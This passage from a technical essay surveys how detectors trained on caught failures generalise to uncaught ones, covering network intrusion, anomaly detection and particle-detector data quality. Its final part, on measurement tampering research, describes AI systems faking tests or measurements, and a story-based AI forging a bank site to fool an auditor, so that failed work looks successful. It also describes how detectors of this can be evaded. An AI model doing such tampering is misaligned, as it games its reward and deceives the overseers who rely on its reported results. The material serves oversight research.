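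Zaro also tested two detectors that learn only from normal traffic, so every attack is equally new to them. An isolation forest flags flows that a few random splits can separate from the rest. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct normal flows, and flags those it reconstructs badly. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the isolation forest found on average 10.5% of attack flows in the six families, and the autoencoder found 4.6%. Both usually ranked attacks as more unusual than normal flows, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90 respectively. But to be flagged, an attack had to look more unusual than 99% of normal traffic, which includes many odd but harmless flows.

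Port scans were the exception. The isolation forest found 61% of them, more than any of the four detectors trained on other attacks. So a model of normal traffic can sometimes catch attacks that a detector trained on labels misses, even if it does worse on average.

*NetVAD* (2026) reports better results for another detector trained only on normal traffic. It also shows that such results are hard to compare without a stated false-positive rate. One earlier model had an F1 score of 0.91 but no published false-positive rate. *NetVAD* calculates from the model's other figures that the rate was about 16%, which would mean about 160,000 false alarms per million normal flows.

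Zaro also tested detectors that learn each known attack as a separate class and flag any flow they can't confidently classify as normal. This raised XGBoost's average on held-out families from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%.

### Where detectors found unseen attacks

Held-out attack families are sometimes easy to find. Zaro repeated the experiment on a second benchmark, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three of the detectors and three seeds. The random forest found 83.3% of held-out attacks on average, XGBoost 71.0% and the 1D-CNN 28.5%. Both tree-based detectors caught all of the unseen password guessing, though XGBoost had caught only 4% of such attacks in the first dataset. They still missed more than half of the port scans.

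Sarhan and colleagues had more encouraging results on UNSW-NB15, a benchmark with nine classes of attack. They held out one class at a time from training. On average, a neural network detected 85.5% of the unseen attack flows and a random forest detected 80.7%, with false-positive rates below 1%. The main exception was fuzzers, which bombard a program with random input to make it fail. The neural network detected 20% of those and the random forest 15%.

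They then used a second version of the dataset, which describes the same recorded traffic with different features. The neural network's detection of unseen fuzzers rose to 76%, and the random forest's rose to 51%. But the random forest's detection of unseen exploits, which are attacks that use a known software flaw, fell from 94% to 59%. Whether an attack counts as new therefore depends partly on the features used to describe it.

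Sarhan and colleagues attribute the missed attacks to the statistical distance between the training data and test data that include the class left out of training. This explanation fits the results only loosely. In the first version, a class called "generic" had the largest distance, yet the neural network found 96% of it. Exploits were about as distant as fuzzers, and both detectors found at least 90% of the exploits. Overall distance is a weak indicator of whether a new attack shares the features that detectors use to recognize known attacks.

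*A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) shows more clearly which features matter. It uses traffic from a gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The data contain 35 types of attack in seven categories. The paper tests a random forest, a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between normal and attack traffic) and a recurrent neural network, all taken from earlier work that reported very high detection rates.

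For three categories of attack, removing the category from training cut the random forest's and the neural network's recall from over 90% to below 30%: false commands to change a device's state, false settings and denial of service. But both detectors still found practically all attacks that sent malicious *function codes*, the numbers that specify what a device should do. Some of the reconnaissance attacks left in training also used codes that never appear in normal operation, so the detectors could learn that such codes are suspicious. A shared feature like this lets a detector generalise from known attacks to new ones.

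Most of the successes seem to have come from this sort of overlap. Two of the categories consist of false sensor readings. A random forest trained only on the first found 55.0% of the attacks in the second. Training on every category except the second raised this to 55.8%, so the five unrelated categories added almost nothing.

The overlap can also work in only one direction, as it did with DoS and DDoS. Three of the attacks send random false pressure readings. Two send absurd values, such as 0 or $6.9 \times 10^{31}$, while the third sends mostly plausible ones, such as 7.52. All three detectors mostly missed the plausible attack unless it was in training. But a random forest trained only on the plausible attack also caught many of the cruder ones. If people tend to catch crude failures first, their labels will do little to help a detector find subtle failures, whereas labels of subtle failures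 could help it find both kinds.

### What a held-out family cannot represent

Researchers already knew every attack family in these tests well enough to stage and label it. If attacks stay uncaught because they resemble the known families less than those families resemble each other, held-out tests will overstate how well detectors find them. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. Missing most port scans shows that the detector can overlook a new kind of attack, whereas catching DDoS may only show that the training data included a similar attack. The result also depends on how researchers divide attacks into families. Removing DoS and DDoS together would have been a harder test than removing either alone.

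These experiments leave the missing family out of training entirely, so Zaro's detectors saw no port scans labeled "normal". In a real network, uncaught attacks are likely to be in the training data with that label. If the existing process never catches a kind of attack, its catch rate $e(x)$ for that kind is zero, and the detector learns that the attack is safe.

Santillana's test of the signature tool Suricata suggests what such labels might look like. Running 52,706 rules on the full recorded traffic from CIC-IDS2017, Suricata flagged 36 of 37 infiltration flows, but only 0.45% of DDoS flows and 0.06% of port-scan flows. A company that took its labels directly from these alerts would record nearly all scanning flows as normal. An analyst could do better by following one alert to the other flows from the same machine, but would have to do this before training.

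These tests can also make detectors look worse than they are, because analysts can follow up alerts. XGBoost flagged about 220 of the 2,309 unseen port-scan flows in each run. If those flows came from one machine, a few alerts might be enough for an analyst to notice the scan, even among some 400 false alarms. Analysts would not have this advantage with an attack that produces only a handful of flows.

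As with corporate fraud, a more realistic test would train the detector only on labels from before the new kind of attack was discovered. A network operator who keeps old traffic could then search it for earlier instances of the attack and check whether the detector flags them. The training data would contain the same wrong labels as in practice, but the test would still leave out attacks that nobody has discovered.

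## Anomaly detectors given examples of known faults

Adding known faults to the training data can make a detector worse at finding other faults, even though it gives the detector more information. On network traffic, a detector trained only on normal flows caught more port scans than detectors also trained on other attacks. Factories, hospitals and laboratories that monitor machines, patients or instruments face a similar choice. They have plenty of normal records and usually a few labelled faults, and they must decide whether to train on both.

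### Deep SVDD and Deep SAD

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) learns from normal data alone. A neural network $\phi$ turns each case $x$ into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. The developer fixes a centre $c$, for example the average position of the training cases before the main training begins. Training then adjusts the network to make the average squared distance from the centre as small as possible, where the distance is

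$$d(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert.$$

This distance is also the anomaly score. The network has to learn the features that normal cases share, so a case without them should get a higher score.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended this method to use labelled faults and called the result Deep SAD. With $n$ unlabelled cases, assumed to be mostly normal, and $m$ labelled faults $\tilde{x}_j$, training minimises

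$$\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i)^2 + \eta \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{d(\tilde{x}_j)^2}\right],$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the labelled faults and is normally 1. (Both methods also have a term that keeps the network's weights small.) A labelled fault at distance 0.1 adds a penalty of 100, and one at distance 10 adds only 0.01, so training pushes known faults away from the centre. They can go in any direction, because the method does not assume that faults resemble each other. Once trained, Deep SAD scores a case in exactly the same way as Deep SVDD, as *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) points out. Any difference in what they detect comes from where the two networks place the cases.

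Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD on three image datasets, each with ten classes. They treated one class as normal, labelled some images from one other class as faults, and tested on all nine other classes. On average across 90 such combinations, the labels improved Deep SAD's results, especially on the most complex images. An ordinary classifier did badly on new classes when it had few labels. They concluded that developers should always prefer training like Deep SAD's when they have some labelled cases.

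### Recall on each kind of fault

An average can hide large losses on particular faults. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured each kind separately. They define the *relative scoring bias* between two detectors as the difference in their recall at the same false-positive rate. If $s$ is the baseline's scoring function and $s'$ is the other detector's, with thresholds $\tau$ and $\tau'$ that give the same false-positive rate, then

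$$\xi(s, s') = \text{recall}(s', \tau') - \text{recall}(s, \tau).$$

Despite the name, a positive value is good, because it means that the second detector finds more faults than the baseline.

Ye and colleagues compared detectors trained with and without labelled faults, setting every threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. In one experiment, images of tops counted as normal and images of every other kind of clothing counted as faults. The table gives recall for Deep SVDD, trained without labelled faults, and for Deep SAD, trained separately with three different sets of them.

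| Fault tested | No labelled faults | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
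| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Shirts look much like tops. Labelling shirts helped the detector find pullovers and coats, which look like shirts, but it then missed most of the boots it would otherwise have caught. Average recall on the eight unlabelled classes rose only from 38% to 40%, although the changes in individual classes ranged from a gain of 78 percentage points to a loss of 63. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore think the labels were harmless.

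The same thing happened with measurements of radio spectrum, where the faults were unauthorised transmissions on cellular frequencies. Deep SVDD caught 99% of both kinds of wideband misuse, but only 3% of one narrowband kind and 2% of another. When Ye and colleagues trained with labelled examples of the first narrowband kind, which looked similar to normal use, recall rose to 99% on that kind and 93% on the other, but fell to 38% and 50% on the two wideband kinds.

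Known faults that looked very different from normal data did little harm. Labelling sneakers improved recall on other shoes and bags and left recall on most other items unchanged. With one of the other detectors, though, recall on trousers fell from 32% to 11%. In the radio data, labelling a wideband kind of fault did no harm but hardly helped with narrowband misuse, where recall stayed at 6% or less.

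### Why the scores move

A made-up example shows how improving recall on one fault can reduce recall on another. Suppose a machine has two independent sensors, and normal readings on each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A normal-only detector scores a reading by its distance from (0, 0), and a threshold of 2.45 gives a 5% false-positive rate. It misses a fault at (2.2, 0) and catches one at (0, 4).

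Now the developer labels the fault at (2.2, 0). The best way to separate it from normal readings is to ignore the second sensor, which contributes only noise. The score becomes the size of the first reading, and the threshold for 5% false positives drops to 1.96. The detector catches the labelled fault but gives the fault at (0, 4) a score of 0, the most normal score possible.

If the labelled fault had been at (10, 0), the original detector would have caught it easily and training would have needed to change the score very little. Deep SAD's penalty works similarly. A known fault far from the centre adds almost nothing to the penalty, but one close to the centre adds a lot, and the network may have to change considerably to move that fault away while keeping normal cases close. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that known faults similar to normal data change the scoring function more,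 and unevenly.

A developer can measure how close the known faults are to normal data, which gives some warning. It is harder to predict which other faults the detector will miss more often. When Ye and colleagues compared images pixel by pixel, bags and dresses were equally close to shirts, yet labelling shirts lowered recall on bags and raised it on dresses. Measuring the relative scoring bias directly requires examples of the other faults. Ye and colleagues also prove how many validation cases are enough to estimate it. The number grows with $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of faults among the cases and $\epsilon$ is the error allowed. The proof assumes that those faults are a fair sample of all faults, which a developer with only caught failures doesn't have.

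### More varied labels

Labelling several kinds of fault reduces the damage. When a tenth of the labelled images were sneakers and the rest were shirts, recall on boots was 87%, compared with 29% when they were all shirts. But recall on trousers, which look unlike both shirts and sneakers, was between 5% and 10% in all three mixtures that Ye and colleagues tried, down from 32% without any labelled faults.

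Variety may not help if the labelled faults have too little influence on training. In *AnoOnly*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained Deep SAD on photographs with one, three or five known classes of fault. Its AUROC on unseen classes fell from 0.688 with one known class to 0.635 with five. When they repeated the labelled faults more often during training, it rose instead, from 0.721 to 0.776. The unseen classes differed each time, so differences in the test may explain some of these changes. Ruff and colleagues had found that more varied labels improved detection overall, but their test included the known classes.

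An ordinary classifier can fail more directly, by learning a feature that only the labelled faults have. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to separate blue faults from normal images, which were red digits of any value and the digit one in any colour. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.75 on faults of all colours. When faults were altered until it classified them as normal, the changes suggested that it had mostly learned to detect blue. Training with handwritten letters in many colours as stand-ins for faults raised the AUROC to 0.98.

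### Filling the gaps with random faults

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains why such stand-ins help. A classifier compares how common a case is among normal data, $h_1(x)$, with how common it is among known faults, $h_-(x)$. Suppose all the patients labelled as ill have high blood pressure. Very low blood pressure is rare among healthy patients but even rarer among those labelled as ill, so the classifier treats it as normal.

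Their remedy is to add synthetic faults spread evenly over all possible values. If known faults make up a share $\tilde{s}$ of the combined faults, and the scale runs from 0 to 1, the classifier now uses the ratio

$$\frac{h_1(x)}{\tilde{s}\,h_-(x) + (1-\tilde{s})}.$$

For example, let $\tilde{s}$ be one half and take these made-up values.

| | Typical pressure | Very low pressure |
|---|---|---|
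| Frequency among normal patients, $h_1$ | 3 | 0.01 |
| Frequency among known faults, $h_-$ | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Ratio without synthetic faults | 30 | 100 |
| Ratio with synthetic faults | 5.5 | 0.02 |

A higher ratio means a more normal patient. Without synthetic faults, the patient with very low pressure looks more normal than a typical patient. Adding synthetic faults lowers that patient's ratio to 0.02 because the denominator can no longer be close to zero.

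Lau and colleagues tested this on network traffic, medical records, product photographs and harmful text. Adding random faults improved an ordinary classifier's score, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds, on 19 of 24 unknown categories. On one kind of network attack, the score rose from 0.35, below the 0.43 expected from guessing, to 0.79. The results for Deep SAD were mixed, perhaps because it already measures distance from normal data and so benefits less from the added faults.

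They also prove that, as the data grow, a suitable neural network approaches the best possible classifier for telling normal cases from the mixture of known and random faults. But real unknown faults may be distributed quite differently from that mixture. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With both of the theorem's smoothness constants set to 1, halving the bound on the excess error takes about six times as much data with two features, and about $3 \times 10^{15}$ times as much with 100. With that many features, evenly spread random faults mostly land far from both normal cases and plausible faults.

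### Invented faults in a particle detector

A developer who knows something about how faults arise can invent more useful examples. Staff at ATLAS, a particle detector at the Large Hadron Collider, must decide which blocks of data, each about a minute long, are good enough to analyse. Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, collected 39,828 of these blocks and planted eight types of fault, such as a dead region or a noisy cell, at three strengths.

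Wang compared two main approaches at a false-positive rate of about 1%. A simple scan looked for the largest deviation between a block and the rest of its run, and needed no examples of faults. A learned detector made of many decision trees used the same deviations but was trained on planted faults from earlier runs. It found 43% of faulty blocks when its training included every type of fault, compared with about 25% for the scan. When Wang left one type out of the training at a time and tested on that type, the learned detector found 17.4% and the scan found 24.5%.

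Some of the losses were on severe faults. The learned detector found 95% of the strongest failures in the muon sectors, the parts of the particle detector that track muons, when its training included that type of fault, and none when Wang left it out. For the strongest noisy cells, recall fell from 100% to 54%. Wang suggests that without these faults in training, the only deviations that large were harmless oddities in real data, so the decision trees treated very large deviations as harmless.

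The training data already contained many synthetic faults, but Wang had made them by rotating, mirroring and rescaling the planted ones. Like slightly altered network attacks, such variations add little information about other kinds. Wang therefore replaced half of them with faults from a *generic prior*, a recipe for random faults based on broad ways in which a detector can fail:

- a surplus or shortage in a random part of one histogram (a chart of particle counts)
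- particles lost or added in a random region, with matching changes in every affected histogram
- a shift in measured energy over part of the detector

The table compares the detectors at a threshold that gives exactly 1% false positives on the test blocks, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Detector | Recall, type in training | Recall, type left out |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, no examples of faults | 24.7% | 24.7% |
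| Learned, planted faults and variations | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| Same detector combined with the scan | 39.2% | 22.5% |
| Learned, half of synthetic faults generic | 40.3% | 33.8% |
| Learned, generic faults only | | 35.7% |

Training on the generic faults nearly doubled recall on unseen types but lowered it by three percentage points on known ones. The detector trained only on generic faults did about as well on unseen types as the one also trained on planted faults, so the catalogue of known faults contributed little there. The generic-only detector's advantage over the scan is less certain, because one unusual run accounts for many of its false alarms. Combining the original learned detector with the scan was less effective, because the two had to share one allowance of false alarms.

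Wang's generic faults worked because they resembled the faults left out of training, which Wang notes had new patterns but arose from the same broad mechanisms of local damage, regional damage and energy shifts. A fault with an entirely different mechanism could leave a pattern that Wang's recipe for generic faults never produces. Wang also chose the recipe using an early sample that overlapped with the test runs, which may have inflated the results somewhat.

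Invented faults also can't help when a real fault leaves too weak a trace. No detector found more than about 1% of the planted failures in one part of the calorimeter, which measures particles' energy. Even a test given the exact pattern to look for found only 14% of the strongest planted failures in the real data. Finding more would require other measurements, such as readings from the individual calorimeter cells, which the public data do not include.

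## Measurement tampering, where failed attempts train a detector for successful ones

The faults Wang planted were guesses about how a particle detector might fail. When somebody is trying to hide a failure, their unsuccessful attempts can supply real examples. If a thief replaces the picture from one security camera but forgets the second, the two pictures will disagree. The owner can label that case as tampering and hope it has something in common with a theft in which the thief replaced both pictures.

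Researchers have tried this on *measurement tampering*, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements of its work so that the work looks successful when it isn't. For example, a coding model that is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests could earn the reward by altering the tests. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets that imitate this situation and compared several ways of detecting the tampering.

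In these datasets, the caught failures are attempts that falsified only some of the measurements, and the uncaught failures are attempts that falsified all of them. The catch rate $e(x)$ is zero for every attempt of the second kind, so reweighting the caught cases can't help. A detector has to rely on something that partial and complete tampering share.

### A diamond in a vault

In the simplest dataset, each case is a short Python program. It starts with a vault, which is a list containing one diamond. A block of code called the protector takes between one and four actions, and then a block called the robber takes between three and five. Three measurements check whether the diamond is still there at the end:

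- The shiniest object in the vault has a shine of 5, like a diamond.
- The hardest object has a hardness of 5, like a diamond.
- The vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

In one example, the protector rewrites the vault's code so that the shine check and the description always indicate a diamond. It also puts a rock as hard as a diamond in the vault. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements are still positive. Without the rock, the hardness check would have been negative and the other two positive.

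When all the measurements are positive, Roger and colleagues call the case a *real positive* if the diamond is there and a *fake positive* if it is gone. They call a case *inconsistent* if some measurements are positive and others are negative.

They generated the programs from 29 easy and 76 hard templates for actions. The easy templates never produce a positive measurement when the diamond is gone. Programs built only from these make up the *trusted set*, where a developer can tell from the measurements whether the diamond is still there. Programs in the *untrusted set* can also use hard templates, and the developer has their measurements but doesn't know which positives are fake. This setup imitates a developer who first trains an AI system to copy human demonstrations, which people understand, and then rewards it for results until its actions become hard to follow.

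The detector should score real positives higher than fake ones. AUROC here compares only these two groups and excludes cases with a negative measurement. Roger and colleagues kept the true labels for evaluation.

Every method starts with a language model trained to predict the measurements from the program, without seeing the results. To predict them well, the model may have to work out whether the diamond is still in the vault, so its internal activations may contain information that the measurements lack. Extracting this information is an example of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes as the problem of getting at what a model knows when its outputs give an incomplete picture.

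Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, described the problem in 2021. They contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence. In the trusted set, the diamond is there exactly when the measurements say so, so both fit the labels perfectly. As with the two worlds of invoices, the labels alone can't determine which one a classifier learns.

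### The four datasets

| Dataset | Training cases | Trusted | Fake positives in training | Fake positives in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 2% | 21% |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% | 40% |

(The vault data come in eight versions of this size, each of which leaves out a random quarter of the hard templates.)

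For *generated stories*, the language model GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. In some of them, the system instead plans to deceive the company's auditor, for example with a forged copy of the bank's website. GPT-4 then predicted what the auditor would find on the website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. Its judgment of whether the money would really be in the account served as the truth. The trusted stories are in very simple English. In the untrusted ones, the system may earn real money by hacking or forgery, so a real positive can sound like tampering.

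*Text properties* is much more artificial. Each case contains a text and a list of conditions, such as "technical tone", each with changes to make to the text if it holds. If the last condition holds, the rewritten text should include expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. Three measurements check the rewritten text for positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. The changes for other conditions can add similar things, so all three measurements can be positive even when the last condition does not hold.

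*Function correctness* is closest to ordinary practice. Each case has a programming problem, a function that may solve it, and five to ten tests. A fake positive is a wrong function that passes every test. For example, a function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first will pass tests on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted set contains only functions with four lines or fewer.

Roger and colleagues wrote the templates and prompts for these fake positives themselves, as network researchers stage their own attacks. None of the fake positives came from an AI system with an incentive to tamper.

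### Training on attempts that partly failed

Their central method, *probing for evidence of tampering*, uses a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input.

1. Train a language model on both sets to predict each measurement and whether all of them are positive.
2. Freeze the model and record its activations at the end of each text.
3. Collect the trusted cases, which contain no tampering, and the inconsistent untrusted cases, which presumably do. Leave out all other untrusted cases.
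4. Train the probe to separate the two groups.
5. Use the probe's scores to rank the untrusted positives, and see whether the real ones rank above the fake ones.

If $h(x)$ stands for the activations, $g_\phi$ for the probe, $T$ for the trusted set and $U^{\text{inc}}$ for the inconsistent untrusted cases, step 4 finds

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim T\,\cup\,U^{\text{inc}}}\left[\text{BCE}\big(g_\phi(h(x)),\, z(m)\big)\right],$$

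where $z(m)$ is 1 if the measurements $m$ agree with each other and 0 if they don't. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label.

In the vault data, step 3 keeps 5,000 trusted and 3,000 inconsistent cases. It leaves out 17,000, including all 2,000 fake positives, so the probe never trains on a fake positive. When Roger and colleagues added the untrusted positives to the training data as "consistent" cases, the method stopped working. A fifth of those positives were fake, and the probe learned to classify them as free of tampering, much as a fraud model learns to classify uncaught frauds as normal when they are recorded that way.

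The probe could also take a shortcut. All its examples without tampering are trusted and all its examples with tampering are untrusted, so it could just learn to tell easy programs from hard ones. That would not help it separate real from fake positives, which are both untrusted. Adding untrusted cases with only negative measurements to the "consistent" group should make the shortcut less useful. This version did about as well as the original on the vault data, but not on the stories.

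### Other methods

Roger and colleagues compared the evidence probe with three methods that don't use inconsistent cases as examples of tampering.

- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives. The untrusted group mixes real and fake cases, but fake ones may look less like trusted cases and so get more extreme scores.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all the measurements were positive, and then trains a probe on the trusted set. The hope is that the probe will have to use the model's information about the diamond instead.
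- *Exclusion fine-tuning* continues to train the whole model. The model learns to predict individual measurements on all cases, but learns to predict whether *all* of them are positive on only some cases. The hope is that this combined prediction will come to depend on the diamond instead of on signs of tampering.

The erasure step treats the activations as a point in space. Let $n$ be the direction, scaled to length 1, from the average untrusted case with a negative measurement to the average untrusted positive. Each point $h$ then becomes

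$$h - \langle h, n\rangle\, n,$$

where $\langle h, n\rangle$ is how far $h$ extends in that direction. After this step, the two groups have the same average position.

Roger and colleagues describe exclusion fine-tuning inconsistently. In the main text, they write that they leave out untrusted cases with a negative measurement when they train the combined prediction, but in their formula and appendix they leave out the untrusted positives. The formula must be right, because all the fake positives are untrusted positives. Leaving out the negatives would keep every fake positive in training and teach the model to treat it as a success.

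Three simpler methods served as baselines: a model trained only on the trusted set, the measurement-predicting model's own confidence, and a probe on that model trained only on trusted cases. To estimate the best achievable score, Roger and colleagues also trained a probe on the true labels, which a real developer would not have.

### Results on each dataset

The table gives the evidence probe's AUROC where available. The bracketed values come from a later rerun by Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They suspect that random differences in training the underlying model explain the higher scores.

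| Dataset | Evidence probe | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.95 (0.985) | All three beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | 0.86 (0.961) | Both probes beat the baselines, exclusion fine-tuning did not |
| Text properties | Better than the baselines, well below the probe with true labels | Dirtiness probing beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | No better than the baselines | None beat the baselines |

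On the stories, some baselines did worse than guessing. A probe trained on simple trusted stories to recognize success tended to score fake positives higher than real ones.

The paper describes the vault result inconsistently. According to the results section, every method falls well short of the probe with true labels, but according to the summary table, four methods come close to it. The scores support the table, at least for the evidence probe. Its AUROC is 0.95 and the maximum is 1, so the gap is at most 0.05. But a small gap in AUROC can mean many more errors. The evidence probe ranks a fake positive above a real one in 5% of pairs, while a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would do so in 1%.

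Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the vault data, and 0.90 when Roger and colleagues dropped the part that trains individual measurements on the remaining untrusted cases. The method may therefore work for a different reason than they had in mind.

A developer also needs a threshold but has no labelled fake positives to set it with. In the vault data, the scores of all the positives formed two overlapping groups. Roger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each and chose a threshold that should let through 5% of the fake positives. The actual share was 3.8% for the evidence probe and 3.5% for the dirtiness probe. They warn that setting a threshold this way may be harder with real data, where different kinds of tampering could form several groups.

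Each version of the vault data leaves out 19 of the hard templates, so Roger and colleagues could also test the detectors on programs with actions that had never appeared in training. The detectors scored similarly on these and on familiar templates. This is better than most of the network detectors did on unseen attacks, although the same people wrote all the templates and many use related tricks.

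### Whether failed and successful attempts share a cause

The argument for the method is that forging a camera picture takes much the same action whether the forgery is good or bad. If the model's activations represent that action, a probe that learns to recognise it in bad forgeries should also recognise it in good ones. Greenblatt (2023), in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, argues that this makes tampering easier to detect than a supervisor's mistakes in general. If an AI system does poor work that its supervisor wrongly approves, there may never be a failed attempt that reveals the problem.

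The results across the four datasets roughly fit this account. Roger and colleagues judged, on general grounds, that failed attempts leave strong evidence in the vault and story data but not in the other two, and the evidence probe did best on those first two. But the datasets also differ in how well the language models predicted the measurements, with AUROCs above 0.9 in the vault and story data and between 0.75 and 0.84 in the others. In function correctness, even training on the true labels gave poor results. The model may be unable to tell whether a function is correct, in which case a probe can't extract that knowledge from it.

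In the vault data, detectors can also do well without learning from failed attempts. In one comparison, the dirtiness probe's AUROC was 0.91, against 0.93 for the evidence probe. Detectors may succeed there just because fake positives are unusual programs. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the generated data rather than their knowledge of code. The stories are better evidence for the shared cause, since the evidence probe did best there and had to distinguish tampering from other dishonest plans.

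A probe can learn the wrong thing from failed attempts. Roger and colleagues modified the stories by adding a passage to each that stated whether the auditor's checks would disagree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The evidence probe then failed. In its training data, "there was tampering" and "the auditor will find evidence of tampering" were always both true or both false, and the added passage made the second much easier to learn. Only the first is true when tampering succeeds completely, and those are the cases the probe is supposed to find.

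Roger and colleagues avoided this damage in some versions by training an entire new model to predict evidence of tampering, without first training it to predict measurements. Those versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95. They suggest that learning to predict measurements had made the first model represent what the auditor would find. A more capable model might represent this without any added passage, because it is good at predicting what people will notice.

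### Where the argument breaks down

Measurements can be inconsistent without any tampering. A wrong function often passes some tests and fails others because of ordinary bugs, and such cases make up 45% of the untrusted set in the function correctness data. A probe trained on them learns what ordinary bugs look like. In the text data, the three measurements can disagree by chance. The label "inconsistent" is then a poor substitute for "tampering", and the probe may learn little about tampering.

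Some tampering leaves no trace when it fails. For example, somebody who controls the computer that stores all the readings can change every measurement in one step. If the attempt fails, nothing changes, and the measurements all correctly show that the diamond is gone. Because the measurements never disagree, the method would have no examples of such an attempt. Roger and colleagues therefore expect the method to work best where an AI system has to tamper with each measurement separately.

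Someone other than the AI system may also tamper with the measurements. In some of the stories, hackers try to make the auditor believe that the system has missed its target. If they fool only one check, the measurements disagree even though the system did nothing wrong. Roger and colleagues also note that the method can't distinguish successful tampering from a case in which an AI system protects the measurements against another party's attack. In both cases, somebody made an attempt that could have left evidence.

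In half of the generated programs, the diamond is safe, but some trick would have made at least one measurement positive even if the diamond were gone. Roger and colleagues kept these programs in training but removed them from the vault test, because a developer can discourage tampering by penalising it whether or not the diamond is there. The published scores therefore show how well a detector separates complete tampering from success without tampering, not how well it finds a diamond that is safe despite tampering.

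**Too few failed attempts.** An AI system that earns rewards only when all the measurements are positive will learn to avoid inconsistent measurements. Suppose a system has lost the diamond and fakes each of three measurements independently with probability $q$. It fakes all three with probability $q^3$ and only some with probability $3q(1-q)$. The table shows the expected counts for 10,000 attempts.

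| Chance of fooling each measurement | Complete successes | Partial failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,250 | 7,500 |
| 90% | 7,290 | 2,700 |
| 99% | 9,703 | 297 |
| 99.9% | 9,970 | 30 |

As the system improves, uncaught failures become more common and the training data for catching them disappear. The vault data contain 1.5 partial failures for every complete success, which implies a $q$ of about 73%. Roger and colleagues chose that ratio, and the ratio for a trained system could be very different.

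They suggest two ways to get more examples. People could stage partial tampering, since fooling one measurement may be feasible even when fooling all of them is too difficult. A developer could also train a copy of the system with a weaker penalty for inconsistency, in an environment where tampering does less harm. Both rely on these attempts resembling the ones the real system would make.

### Detection without failed attempts

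Daniels and colleagues' method, ACE, uses no measurements from the untrusted set, so it could in principle work where failed attempts leave no trace. It trains two classifiers that must both fit the trusted labels but disagree about some of the untrusted cases. During training, it finds the $k$ untrusted cases that best fit the pattern "no diamond" for the first classifier and "diamond" for the second, and minimises

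$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}\Big[-\log p_1(\text{no diamond}\mid x_i)\;-\;\log p_2(\text{diamond}\mid x_i)\Big],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two classifiers' probabilities. This makes them disagree more confidently on cases where they already tended to disagree. If it works, the first classifier learns whether the diamond is there and the second learns whether the measurements say so.

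The evidence probe was the best method on both datasets, but ACE came within one percentage point of the probe's AUROC on the vault data and clearly beat the baselines on the stories. It's encouraging that a detector can do this well without labels for partial failures.

But the unlabelled cases must include successful tampering, and the developer has to assume a minimum for how often the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set this minimum at 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fake positives. In their tests on other data, ACE did poorly when the assumed minimum was above the true share. A developer who doesn't know how many failures went uncaught could easily set it too high. The classifiers can also disagree about something irrelevant, such as a program's length, if it fits the trusted labels.

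Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), needs no examples of tampering. A developer first finds the normal reason for a regularity in trusted data, such as why the model predicts pictures that show the diamond in the vault. The developer then checks whether the same reason explains the model's prediction on a new case. If the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the camera feed is forged, the normal explanation should fail, even if nobody has seen that kind of forgery before.

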